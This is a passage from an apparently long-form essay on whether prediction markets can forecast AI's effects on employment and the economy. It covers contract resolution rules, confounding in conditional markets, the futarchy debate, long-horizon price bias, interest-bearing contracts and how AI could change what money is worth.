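| Cancellation | If BLS has changed the category in any other way, or neither source has a figure by mid-2033, each side receives its average price over the 30 days before the problem became public. |

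BLS counted 324,230 people in this occupation in May 2025, so the threshold is a 23% fall. The 259,000 threshold is the same percentage fall from the combined total of 335,790. The deadline for the source is late to allow for delays like the one after the 2025 shutdown, when the OEWS release slipped from early April to mid-May. However, traders' money stays tied up while they wait. If the contract is cancelled when YES has averaged 30 cents, YES holders receive 30 cents and NO holders receive 70, so the exchange needs no extra money.

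Suppose the new job categories include a small occupation, claims software supervisors, that draws on both claims adjusters and computer support staff. The rules would cancel the contract even if only a few hundred adjusters had moved into it. In 2010, solar panel installers became a separate occupation that overlapped with carpenters, electricians and roofers, and BLS ignored the overlap in its estimates for those trades. The contract should likewise stand whenever BLS treats the old occupation as continuing.

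A sudden collapse is harder to measure. Suppose employment stays at 320,000 until early 2031, when insurers move half of their adjusters to other work without changing their total staff. True employment falls to 160,000, but only one of the six survey rounds behind the May 2031 estimate comes after the change. If the rounds count equally, the estimate is about 293,000 and the contract settles as NO. A similar contract for May 2032 would settle as YES, because three of its six rounds would come after the change, bringing the estimate down to 240,000. The sponsor should offer contracts for several consecutive years and warn readers that the price is a forecast of a slow-moving average.

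Insurers might also replace 80,000 employees with freelance adjusters. OEWS doesn't count the self-employed, so the contract could pay YES even though just as many people were doing the work. The household survey counts them, but it covers far fewer people and gives a noisier figure for a single occupation. The sponsor could leave the original contract unchanged and open a second one based on the household survey. If YES then traded much higher on the OEWS contract than on the household one, traders would probably be expecting a shift to freelancing.

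## Can a conditional price show what AI would do to the economy?

A contract on how many people will have jobs can pay out for reasons unrelated to AI. A conditional contract, which applies only if AI advances, is more relevant to AI's effect because its price is a forecast of employment in that case. But the futures where AI advances may differ from the rest in other ways too, so reading the price as the effect of AI can be misleading.

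Suppose an exchange lists a contract on E, the event that an AI system passes a demanding test of office work by the end of 2030. It lists another on U, the event that US unemployment averages more than 7% in 2031. E trades at 30 cents and U at 25. If these prices are read as probabilities, the chance of U given E could be anything from zero to 83%.

### Two ways to build the contract

The exchange can narrow this range to a single figure by adding a joint contract, which pays $1 only if both events happen. If the joint contract trades at 4.5 cents, then:

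P(U given E) = P(U and E) / P(E) = 0.045 / 0.30 = 15%

The prices also give the risk of high unemployment without advanced AI. A contract that pays if unemployment is high and AI fails the test must be worth 25 − 4.5 = 20.5 cents, and one that pays whenever AI fails the test is worth 70 cents. Dividing 20.5 by 70 gives a risk of about 29%, so advanced AI seems to halve the risk of high unemployment.

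The Iowa market used joint contracts in the 2004 presidential race. One contract paid one cent for each percentage point of the two-party vote that the Democrats won, but only if they nominated John Edwards. *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) reports that it cost 8.2 cents on 29 January, while the matching contract on the Republican vote cost 6.6 cents. The pair would pay $1 if Edwards became the nominee, so their combined price of 14.8 cents implied a 14.8% chance that he would. Dividing 8.2 by 14.8 gave an expected Democratic vote of 55% with Edwards, compared with 50% with John Kerry.

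Alternatively, the exchange can refund everyone if the condition fails. A trader pays 15 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an AI system passes the test and unemployment is high. If no system passes, she gets her 15 cents back. The price is itself the conditional forecast, so no division is needed. In their 2004 paper, Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggested a contract of this kind on the price of oil if Saddam Hussein lost power.

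The two designs should give the same answer, because a trader can build the refund contract from contracts of the other kind. For 15 cents, she can buy one joint contract (4.5 cents) and 0.15 of a contract that pays $1 if AI fails the test (10.5 cents). She collects $1 if AI passes the test and unemployment is high, gets her 15 cents back if AI fails the test, and loses her money otherwise. If the prices of the two versions differed by more than the trading costs, someone could profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one.

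Refund contracts are easier to interpret, but the trader in the example has a 70% chance of waiting four years just to get her money back. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), a post from the play-money site Manifold, argues instead for a single market covering every combination of condition and outcome.

### The same prices with no effect from AI

Now suppose that AI has no effect on unemployment. What matters is whether there is an investment boom in the late 2020s, which has a 50% chance. A boom pays for more computers and researchers, so it raises the chance of advanced AI from 10% to 50%. It also creates jobs, so it lowers the chance of high unemployment from 40% to 10%. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, we would expect these numbers:

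| | AI arrives | ...and unemployment is high | AI doesn't arrive | ...and unemployment is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 250 | 25 (10%) | 250 | 25 (10%) |
| No boom | 50 | 20 (40%) | 450 | 180 (40%) |
| Total | 300 | 45 (15%) | 700 | 205 (29%) |

AI arrives in 300 of the 1,000 futures, unemployment is high in 250, and both happen in 45. These counts match the prices of 30, 25 and 4.5 cents. Within each row, the risk of high unemployment is the same with AI as without it. The overall risk differs only because five-sixths of the futures with AI have a boom, compared with about a third of those without AI.

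Conditional prices could even make AI appear to lower the risk of high unemployment when it raises that risk. If AI raised the risk by five percentage points, with or without a boom, the conditional prices for high unemployment would be 20% with AI and 29% without.

Statisticians call the boom a confounder, meaning something that influences both the condition and the outcome. Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, described this problem for markets in general and gave an example in which a society makes the wrong decision by following the prices. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), added that causation can also run backwards. Suppose a climate treaty has no effect on emissions, but rising emissions frighten voters into demanding one. Emissions will then be higher in scenarios with a treaty than in those without. An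 AI contract that measured unemployment before 2030 would have the same problem, because a slump could delay AI by reducing investment.

Dynomight also discussed a play-money market from 2022 on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. The prices implied an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. The obvious explanation for the gap is that a no-fly zone could lead to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft, and Dynomight thought this was probably correct. But a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and so more likely to take other dangerous steps.

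A confounder can produce large errors. During 2004, US share prices and the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election moved together so closely that some commentators expected his victory to raise share prices by about 20%. As Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out, economic news was moving both prices. Election night offered a cleaner test because leaked exit polls and then the real count changed Bush's chances within hours, while there was little other news. Share price movements that night implied an effect of 2.5% to 4%.

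### The dispute over decision markets

In 1999, Hanson proposed that organisations use conditional prices to inform their decisions. A company's board, for example, could compare the expected share price if it fires the chief executive to the expected price if it doesn't. He later called governing this way "futarchy".

Critics reply that a conditional price is evidential, meaning that it estimates the outcome we should expect on learning that the board fired the chief executive. The board needs a causal estimate of what would happen as a result of firing him. Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) argues that the two estimates can differ even when the board promises to do whatever the market recommends.

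Imagine two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads on each toss. Coin B is rigged to give the same result every time, and there is a 59% chance that the result is heads. People trade a contract on each coin that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. The organiser will toss the coin whose contract has the higher final price and refund everyone who bet on the other.

Coin A is the better choice for anyone who wants heads. But suppose somebody is likely to find out before trading ends whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will toss it, and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser won't toss it, and holders will get their money back. A contract on coin B is therefore worth close to $1 at the start, while one on coin A is worth about 60 cents.

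Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders and revealed the nature of coin B a day before the market closed. Until then, the traders priced coin B far above coin A. Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can fix the problem in general if the organiser cancels all bets when the final price is too low. A trader who expects a refund in some scenarios has no reason to let her beliefs about them affect her bid.

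In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson agreed that prices in the coin examples are badly biased. He blamed new information that appears after traders set a price but before somebody decides. An organisation can avoid this by announcing when it is about to decide and by letting insiders trade, so that the price includes what they know. If it isn't sure when to act, it can hold a market at each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* adds that, across many possible relationships between the two outcomes, the bias rarely reverses the market's advice.

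Hanson's reply seems reasonable for a board judging its chief executive, but it doesn't help with E, because nobody will decide at an announced moment whether advanced AI arrives. The order of events that Hanson warns against is unavoidable here, since investors, laboratories and governments will respond between now and 2030 to a great deal of news that today's traders don't have. Much of that news will also be relevant to unemployment.

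### Can anyone isolate AI's effect?

Randomising the condition would remove every confounder. In Dynomight's version, a decision maker rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19 she refunds all bets and does as she likes, and she may use the prices to decide. On 20 the bets stand and she tosses a coin to choose. Traders care only about the cases where the coin decides, so their prices are causal. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes letting the bets stand only once in a thousand times. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for.)

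One commenter there noted that randomization works only for actions by people who agree to take part. Nobody can randomly decide whether the world gets advanced AI, but a firm could randomly choose which of its 200 offices receive an AI system, and a market could forecast the effect on staff numbers. That forecast would be causal and useful to the firm, but it wouldn't show the effect on national unemployment, because people who lose jobs at one office may find work elsewhere, and cheaper services may create jobs in other industries.

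Hanson has suggested using elections as natural experiments, with bets that stand only if the vote is nearly tied, so that chance more or less picks the winner. The equivalent for AI would compare futures in which a system passes the test just before the end of 2030 with futures in which one passes just after. This comparison might remove most confounders, but it would also remove most of the effect. A president who wins by one vote still has the full powers of the office, whereas getting an AI system in January rather than December makes little difference to the economy.

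Finer conditions work perfectly in the boom example. The exchange could list separate contracts for futures with and without a boom:

| Condition | Price of the condition | Price of the condition and high unemployment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and a boom | 25 cents | 2.5 cents | 10% |
| Boom, no AI | 25 cents | 2.5 cents | 10% |
| AI, no boom | 5 cents | 2 cents | 40% |
| Neither | 45 cents | 18 cents | 40% |

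The ratios show that AI makes no difference. But someone first had to identify the boom as a confounder and define it well enough to settle a contract. Traders may know of other confounders, such as a change of government or a war over Taiwan, and each one the exchange adds doubles the number of conditions. Hanson noted in his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, that *N* events already allow about *N*² conditional forecasts, far more than a small group of traders can keep accurate.

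Adding the wrong extra conditions can also introduce errors. Dynomight points out that we must include every common cause of the original condition and the outcome but leave out anything that the original condition causes. An investment boom could be either. It might pay for the research that leads to advanced AI, or it might begin because investors see that a laboratory is close to success. In the second case, AI's progress creates jobs through the boom, and comparing only futures with a boom would hide this benefit.

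A condition that settles soon leaves less time for confounders to appear. Dynomight suggests, for example, betting on a company's share price two years from now if the board fires the chief executive within a month. The price could still mislead if traders suspected that the company's new owner hated the chief executive and planned to ruin the business as well as fire him. An AI contract could ask whether a system will pass the test within three months. By then traders would know whether a boom was under way, but they would learn only about an unusually early arrival, which might be very unlikely.

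Scott Alexander (2026), in *Mantic Monday*, proposed a way to avoid the wait. His method starts with a pair of contracts on economic growth, one for each party winning an election, and adds a second pair on what the first pair's prices will be the day before the vote. In his example, striking oil would help both the economy and the Republicans, so the first pair's prices imply that Democratic policies add 1.4 points to growth, when the true figure is 3. By the day before the election everyone knows whether oil was struck, so the second pair gives the correct 3 points. Alexander grants that anything still hidden from traders on that day could distort the result.

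His method would also work in the boom example if E could happen only on a known date. The day before, both conditional prices would be 10 cents after a boom and 40 cents without one. Traders today would therefore expect 25 cents for each, and the difference would correctly be zero. But a system could pass the test at any time before the deadline. Even if a sponsor held the test on a fixed date, the systems would be just as useful to employers the day before it as the day after. Alexander's method suits scheduled decisions, such as a vote in Congress on restricting AI.

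Wolfers and Zitzewitz borrowed another method from econometrics, instrumental variables. It needs an event that changes the chance of the condition but affects the outcome in no other way. Their example was an imagined scandal that destroys Edwards's only rival. For AI, the event might be a court ruling against training models on copyrighted text. Suppose that, in contracts conditional on the ruling, the chance of E falls from 30% to 20% and the chance of high unemployment falls from 25% to 24%. Dividing the one-point drop by the ten-point drop gives 0.1, which implies that advanced AI raises the risk of high unemployment by 10 percentage points.

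But if the unemployment price is wrong by one cent, the estimate becomes zero or 20 points. The ruling would probably also affect jobs directly, by stopping work on data centres. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warned that small price errors would greatly change the answer and that manipulators could exploit this. Their method is the only one here that could in principle measure the national effect of an event that nobody controls, but prices in a thin market would not be precise enough for it.

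### Planning for a future with advanced AI

Many people don't need the causal figure. For example, an official who runs a state's unemployment fund may want to know how much money to hold if advanced AI arrives. She can't affect whether it arrives, and her fund will pay the same benefits whether AI or something else put people out of work, so the 15% is the forecast she needs, provided the prices are accurate.

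Dynomight gives a medical example of the difference. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, largely because they tend to be thinner, richer and healthier in other ways. A life insurer could reasonably use this figure to set premiums, but a doctor who used it to predict the effect of prescribing vitamin D would greatly overestimate the benefit.

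The official should still ask what else traders expect in the futures with AI. In the boom example, her 15% is a weighted average of a 10% risk with a boom and a 40% risk without one. If AI has arrived by 2030 without a boom, she should switch to 40%. Anyone using survey forecasts for a scenario of rapid AI progress should likewise ask what else the respondents expect in that scenario.

Conditional prices could mislead a government that is considering whether to block advanced AI. The prices suggest that a future without AI has a 29% risk of high unemployment, but if AI has no effect on unemployment, successfully blocking it would leave the risk at 25%, the price of the ordinary unemployment contract. Dynomight advises running more conditional markets and treating their prices sceptically, as one piece of observational evidence.

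### When advanced AI is a long shot

This calculation assumes that the prices are accurate enough to divide. They may be when E trades at 30 cents. If the exchange quotes whole cents, the joint contract will show 4 or 5 cents instead of 4.5, and the ratio will be 13% or 17% instead of 15%.

Now suppose the test is so hard that E has only a 2% chance, and the risk of high unemployment given E is still 15%. The joint contract is worth 0.3 cents. Rounded to whole cents, its price is zero, so the implied risk is also zero. If a single buyer pushes the price up to 1 cent, the implied risk is 50%. Quoting prices in tenths of a cent would help a great deal, since rounding alone would then leave the implied risk between about 12% and 18%.

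Thin trading adds errors that smaller price steps can't remove. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe an event with a true chance of 3%, where the market maker and the other traders each face costs of 1 cent per contract. The market maker buys at 2 cents and sells at 4, so other traders will buy only if they think the chance is above 5%, and sell only if they think it is below 1%. People whose estimates fall in between, which may be more accurate, don't trade. If E's quotes are 1 and 3 cents and the joint contract's are 0 and 1, the ratio of the joint price to E's price could be anything from zero to 100%.

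The refund design avoids the division but gives traders very little reason to correct the price. A trader who sees a contract at 15 cents and thinks it is worth 25 expects to gain 10 cents if the bet stands. With a 30% chance of the bet standing, her expected gain is 3 cents. With a 2% chance, it is 0.2 cents, and her money is locked up in the meantime.

A sponsor could raise the stakes to make up for the low chance that bets stand. The LessWrong post considers a sponsor who would spend $10,000 subsidising an ordinary market. If bets stand only once in a thousand times, she must offer $10 million to attract the same effort, but an insurer could cover that payout for about $10,010. Commenters doubted this price because money set aside for the payout could be earning interest elsewhere. The insurer also needs many clients whose dice rolls are independent. Markets conditional on advanced AI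 would all stand at the same time, so their insurer would have to pay every client at once.

### The conditional questions that exist

A few questions of this kind exist on sites where people don't trade for ordinary money. Metaculus's *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth?* (2024) had 32 forecasters by June 2025. Their median was 9.4% a year, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 3.9% to 23.3%. The forecast covers only futures with AGI, so part of the growth could come from other things those futures have in common. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* describes conditional questions in Metaculus's tournament on labour automation, about how the forecasts would change without further AI progress or with strong GDP growth. These questions are a step towards more specific conditions.

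The Manifold market *Within how many years after AGI has been achieved will the U.S. nominal GDP double?* starts counting from a widely recognised declaration that an AI system has achieved AGI or passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Those are very different achievements, and a trader who expects them to be several years apart can't tell which one the count will start from.

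Manifold's *Will AGI cause US nominal GDP to at least double* between 2025 and 2035 has rules that mention only GDP, although its title asks about causation. It would resolve YES if GDP doubled mostly because of inflation and nobody ever built AGI. Doubling in ten years takes growth of about 7.2% a year before adjusting for inflation. In April 2025, the market stood at 47%, with six traders and 118 units of play money traded.

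## Do prices stay accurate when the answer is years away?

A contract on the US economy in 2031 ties up its buyers' money for about five years. Maresca's trader expects to gain 10 cents on a 50-cent contract, a return of 20%. Over five years that is only 3.7% a year, so she buys a 4% bond instead, and the contract stays at 50 cents even though she believes the price is wrong.

A trader could plan to sell the contract before 2031, but the buyer will also have to wait for the payout and will pay less for that reason.

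### The value of a delayed dollar

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, write the cost of waiting as a discount on the price:

price = expected payoff × D(t)

Here D(t) is the value today of a dollar certain to arrive in *t* years. If traders want a 4% annual return for waiting, D(5) is 1/1.04⁵, or 0.82, and D(10) is 0.68. Even if everyone is sure a contract will pay $1, they will offer only 82 cents for it five years ahead and 68 cents ten years ahead.

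For months, the NO side of a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 traded at around 96 cents. A buyer at that price earned about 4.2% by waiting for most of the year, roughly what she could have earned elsewhere, so the price didn't mean that traders saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming.

The formula can't hold for YES and NO at once. If everyone agreed that an event in five years had a 60% chance, the formula would give a price of 49 cents for YES and 33 for NO, for a total of 82 cents. But the exchange must pay the winner $1, so it creates a new pair of contracts only when the two buyers together put up $1. Gebele and Matthes therefore estimate D from contracts with a nearly certain outcome, where the likely side sells at a discount and the unlikely side is overpriced by the same number of cents.

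### Why the error runs toward 50%

When a contract trades at 20 cents, a YES buyer pays 20 cents and a NO buyer pays 80. Suppose the contract settles in a year and a bond returns 4% over the same period. A trader who thinks YES is worth 22 cents expects a 10% return and buys it. Another trader thinks YES is worth 18 cents, which is just as far from the price, but she would have to pay 80 cents for a NO contract she values at 82. Her expected return is 2.5%, so she prefers the bond. As a result, more traders push the price up than down. Above 50 cents, NO is cheaper than YES and the pressure is downward. Antweiler's *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012) identifies this asymmetry as the source of the bias.

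Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out who stays away. In their model, traders ignore risk, hold their contracts until settlement and earn no interest. A trader buys YES only if her estimate of the chance is above *p* × *b*, where *p* is the price and *b* is what a dollar would have grown to elsewhere by settlement. She buys NO only if her estimate is below 1 − (1 − *p*) × *b*. For five years at 4%, *b* is about 1.22, which gives these thresholds:

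| Price of YES | Buy YES if the chance is above | Buy NO if the chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 60.8% | 39.2% |
| 30 cents | 36.5% | 14.8% |
| 20 cents | 24.3% | 2.7% |
| 10 cents | 12.2% | never |

If a five-year contract trades at 20 cents, someone who thinks the true chance is 5% won't bet against the event. At 10 cents, even someone certain the event won't happen won't bet against it, because she would pay 90 cents now for a dollar in five years, which is worth 82 cents today. In this model, the price can't fall below about 18 cents for a five-year contract or 32 cents for a ten-year contract, however unlikely the event.

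At any price, a trade requires the buyer's and seller's estimates to be at least 22 percentage points apart if the market resolves in five years, and 48 points apart if it resolves in ten. Opinions about AI may well differ that much, but then only people with strong views trade, and a labour economist with a moderate estimate keeps her money in bonds.

Page and Clemen proved that a small increase in the cost of waiting moves the price toward 50% if traders' beliefs cluster around a single peak. They found the same effect in every market of 10,000 traders they simulated, whether the traders were cautious or ignored risk. But beliefs about AI may have two peaks. If one camp puts the chance of mass unemployment at 5% and the other at 70%, a five-year wait deters neither camp from trading at 25 cents, so the price need not move.

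The bias also shrinks as settlement approaches, so prices drift without any news. At 4% annual interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in five years rises from 82 to 85 cents during the first year, while the opposite side falls from 18 to 15. Someone following a contract on mass job losses might take such a fall to mean traders had become less worried.

*Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, observes that candidates with no chance, such as Hillary Clinton in 2024, often cost 4 or 5 cents early in an election, about what a one-year wait would explain. But some real prices are lower than the model allows. Page and Clemen found trades below 5 cents in contracts with more than a year to run. A trader who could earn 5% elsewhere should not have wanted to sell at those prices. They suggest that some of the people who made these trades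 enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price. A very low price on a distant event may therefore come from people with unusual motives.

### How large is the bias in practice?

Page and Clemen tested their model on 1,787 markets and 512,612 trades from Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. Contracts that traded at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. The errors were larger in political markets, where contracts at those prices paid out 10.9% and 92.8% of the time. The bias was stronger in prices from more than 100 days before settlement.

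Maresca puts the bias beyond 100 days at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points, but that range may rest on a misreading. In Page and Clemen's results, 4.7 points is the error for contracts priced at 20 cents across all horizons, and 10.9% is how often political contracts at that price paid out. The size of the bias at long horizons is unclear, though its direction is clear.

The longest Intrade market ran for 649 days. In the category that included economic events, along with the Academy Awards and reality television, no market ran longer than 107 days. Extending the trend in bias to distant dates doesn't work. When Maresca did this for a two-year horizon, he got biases of more than 30 points, which he considers implausible.

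Traders could have profited from the bias by buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below it. When Page and Clemen applied this rule to the later half of their data, it earned 9.55% on average, before accounting for how long the money was tied up. The profit disappeared only for a trader who required a return of 25% a year. The rule was therefore a better investment than government bonds, so the return on bonds can't fully explain why the bias lasted. Page and Clemen point out that the best traders have better alternatives than bonds. A trader who gains 2% on each of five consecutive short bets earns more than 10% in total, and she would miss all five if her money were tied up in a long contract.

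Neither the size of the trades nor the total volume had a significant effect on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Sponsors who subsidise AI contracts may therefore attract more trades without removing a bias that comes from the length of the wait.

#### Separating the wait from the doubt

A long-dated contract might trade at 92 cents because traders want compensation for waiting or because they see a real chance of losing. Gebele and Matthes tried to separate these causes using Polymarket records up to the end of 2025. They selected contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least seven consecutive days. For each length of time left until resolution, they took the highest prices, assumed that traders paying them had almost no doubt about the outcome, and treated the gap between those prices and $1 as compensation for waiting.

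They then asked how much of the underpricing this cost could explain. Among 4,273 markets with prices of at least 90 cents, the likely side's payoff exceeded its price by another 1.7 cents for every extra 100 days to settlement. The table shows this figure after they corrected prices with three estimates of the cost of waiting, each based on a slightly different cut-off for the "highest" prices.

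| Average cost of waiting, per year | Extra underpricing per 100 days | Share of the pattern removed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.7 cents | |
| 3.06% | 0.9 cents | 48% |
| 4.36% | 0.7 cents | 60% |
| 6.89% | 0.2 cents | 88% |

The correction worked slightly better, removing 56% to 93%, when the cost of waiting was estimated from one set of events and applied to another. So that cost seems to be common to the whole exchange.

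The 48% figure is probably the most reliable of the three. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that any doubt about the outcome still reflected in the selected prices makes the estimated cost too high, and this problem is worst for the 6.89% estimate. They also excluded markets whose prices later reversed sharply, which makes the remaining contracts look safer than they could have looked to traders at the time and could exaggerate the underpricing itself.

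Correcting for the wait also improves forecasts less than these percentages suggest. For contracts more than 180 days from settlement, the correction reduced the calibration error by 20% but reduced the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, by only 0.6%. Most of the error at that distance comes from not knowing the future, which adjusting for interest can't fix.

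#### Does the subject matter?

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) used 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to measure calibration by subject and time to settlement. Its measure is a slope that equals 1 when prices match how often events happen and rises above 1 when prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before settlement and 1.32 when settlement was more than a month away. At a slope of 1.32, a 70-cent contract has about a 75% chance of paying out.

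Le's finance category covers economic indicators, interest rates and share indices. Its slope was 1.42 between a week and a month ahead, and 1.20 at more than a month. At a slope of 1.20, a 20-cent contract has roughly a 16% chance of paying. This is the closest evidence we have for a contract on unemployment, but it mixes several subjects and puts everything beyond a month in one group. Technology has no category of its own, and Le left Polymarket's technology launches in a miscellaneous group that he didn't analyse.

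Le's results also show that waiting can't be the only reason prices are compressed. Political contracts had a slope of 1.48 between 12 and 24 hours before settlement, when a 4% annual return amounts to only about a hundredth of a per cent. Bürgi and colleagues found that modest disagreement among traders, combined with a slight tendency to overstate small chances, could reproduce the bias in Kalshi's prices. Both could easily be stronger for AI, where people disagree widely and have few past cases to learn from.

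A biased price can still be more useful than the alternatives. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared the Iowa market with 964 polls from five US presidential elections. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time, and it also beat the polls more than 100 days before the vote. But these forecasts were still made only months ahead, and everyone knew the election date.

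### An experiment with simulated traders

Nobody can rerun a real market with a different settlement date, so Maresca ran simulated ones. He used the language model GPT-5.2 to play ten traders, each starting with $10,000. The contract's true chance of paying was either 5% or 95%. The traders didn't know this, but each saw 200 random draws at that probability, enough to estimate it fairly accurately.

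After ten rounds of trading, the traders could invest their remaining cash in a safe asset or a risky one. Maresca tested horizons of four days and two years, with and without interest on the contracts, and ran each of the four combinations 100 times. Over two years, the safe asset returned 8% and the risky one returned 20% on average. Interest-bearing contracts paid the same 8% on their market value.

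| Horizon | Interest | Average error of the final price | Share of wealth in contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four days | No | 2.0 points | 74.9% |
| Two years | No | 2.8 points | 16.9% |
| Four days | Yes | 2.0 points | 74.4% |
| Two years | Yes | 2.1 points | 61.6% |

Without interest, the longer horizon added 0.72 points to the error. Paying interest removed about 83% of this increase. The gap between the traders' reported estimates and the price widened by almost the same amount as the error. So the longer horizon had made traders less willing to correct a price they thought was wrong, rather than worse at judging the probability.

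Paying interest affected participation much more than accuracy, more than tripling the share of wealth that traders committed to the two-year contract. Maresca thinks this may matter more than the gain in accuracy because thin markets are easier to manipulate. Interest had less effect on the spread between buying and selling prices, which fell from 2.7 to 2.3 cents in the two-year markets but was 1.3 cents or less in the four-day markets.

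A version of Antweiler's theory adapted to the experiment had predicted a bias of about 6 points, so Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem. The experiment supports this only weakly. The effect was 0.72 points with the last trade as the price, but 0.40 points and no longer statistically significant with the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers.

The traders were also unusually well suited to the task. They all had good information about the chance, whereas traders in a 2031 employment contract would have little. In trial runs, traders with a low tolerance for risk put nearly all their money in the outside assets, and Maresca left them out of the main experiment. Such people are among those a long horizon would keep out of a real market, so the price would not reflect what they know. Ten copies of one language model may also agree more than ten people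 would, although Maresca gave them different attitudes to risk and different draws.

### Paying people to wait

The obvious remedy is to pay interest on the money in the contracts. The exchange can afford this because it holds $1 for every pair of YES and NO contracts and can invest it. Kalshi announced in October 2024, in *Great deal. Bad graphic design*, that customers would earn 4.05% a year on both cash and open positions. It now pays 3.50% to US customers whose balance averages at least $250 over a month.

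If bonds yield 4%, this interest cuts the cost of waiting to about half a per cent a year. A guaranteed dollar in five years is then worth nearly 98 cents today instead of 82, and two traders' probability estimates need to differ by only about 2.4 percentage points, instead of 22, before both want to trade. That would remove most of the bias that comes from waiting.

Kalshi can change the interest rate it pays at any time, so the buyer of a five-year contract doesn't know what she will earn. It also pays interest on a contract's current value, not on what the customer paid. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price falls to 25. She now earns interest on $250 instead of $500, while the traders on the other side earn interest on more.

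Evidence is mixed on whether paying traders interest keeps long-term prices accurate. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts traded closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket at most horizons, as one would expect if interest helps, but the two exchanges also differ in their customers, fees and rules. Intrade's prices were biased even though it paid interest on balances above $20,000. Page and Clemen thought the rate might have been too low for traders who could earn more from shorter-term bets. Kalshi's interest programme is only about two years old, so nobody can yet check its effect on a five-year contract.

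Since September 2025, Polymarket has paid a reward of 4.00% a year on selected markets, which it says is meant to keep long-term prices accurate. It funds the reward from its own treasury and can change the rate. The eligible markets cover US elections, whether certain national leaders will leave office, and a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, but none covers AI or the economy.

Paying interest on a few markets could harm the rest. Polymarket pays it on both YES and NO contracts, so a trader can hold equal numbers of each in an eligible market and earn 4% a year without betting on the outcome. Gebele and Matthes warn that traders may then want a higher return to hold contracts without the reward, though they saw no clear sign of this in recent data. A sponsor of AI contracts could avoid the problem by paying the reward itself, which at 4% would cost $40,000 a year for a million pairs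 of contracts.

Another approach is to return some of the money early. Suppose a market divides the possible US participation rates for 2031 into eight bands, and seven of them have become very unlikely. If a trader holds a NO contract on each of the seven, at least six must pay, because only one band can win. In some markets of this type, Polymarket lets traders exchange such a set for cash and a YES contract on the remaining band, so she would get $6 now and wait for at most one more dollar. By Gebele and Matthes's formula, each NO contract should then trade at about 97 cents, not 82.

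Each unlikely band would cost about 2.5 cents instead of 18, a great improvement for anyone interested only in that band. But exchanging contracts spreads the error over more outcomes without reducing the total, because the seven bands together would still cost 18 cents and the likely band would still trade at 82.

Interest at bond rates also doesn't fully compensate people who would otherwise own shares. If a trader expects 7% a year from shares and Kalshi pays her 3.5%, she values a contract certain to pay $1 in five years at only 85 cents. This comparison is a little unfair because shares can fall, but many long-term savers make it. Antweiler proposes that the exchange invest each trader's money in a diversified portfolio suited to that trader's attitude to risk. The Foresight Institute's early market was backed by index funds, and Hanson's split assets achieve something similar by dividing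 a fund share between the two sides of a bet.

If a contract is backed by shares in a fund, these traders avoid most of the cost of waiting, because the winner also receives what the fund has earned. This works better for contracts on rainfall or elections than for contracts on AI, because progress in AI could change the fund's value.

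## Would a price still be a probability if AI changes what money is worth?

Paying interest compensates traders for waiting, but how useful a dollar is in 2031 also depends on what has happened by then. A worker who has lost her job to a machine needs the dollar badly, while the machine's owner may hardly notice it. If AI has killed everyone, the dollar is worth nothing. The earlier result that a price equals the traders' budget-weighted average belief does not account for this. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed that the event being bet on changes traders' wealth only through their bets, so nobody in their model buys a contract as insurance.

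### What a dollar is worth in each future

Economists describe these differences with the stochastic discount factor, M, which is the value today of one extra unit of consumption in a particular future state of the world. M is high in futures where people are poor and low in futures where they are rich. Leaving interest aside, the price of an event contract is:

price = E[M × 1(event)] / E[M]

Here 1(event) equals 1 in futures where the event happens and 0 in the others, and E is the probability-weighted average over all futures. E[M] is the price of a dollar guaranteed on the settlement date, so dividing by it removes interest. If M is the same in every future, it cancels out and the price equals the probability.

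Suppose all traders agree that an event has a 20% chance, and let M be 1 in futures where it doesn't happen. Under logarithmic utility, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to her.

| If the event happens, traders' consumption... | M | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 1 | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) | 20 cents |
| doubles | ½ | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) | 11 cents |
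| halves | 2 | 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) | 33 cents |
| ends, or no longer depends on money | 0 | 0 / (0 + 0.8) | 0 cents |

In the last row, the price is zero whatever the probability. A trader might hope to sell the contract before the event, but the buyer would also be paying for something that can never be worth having.

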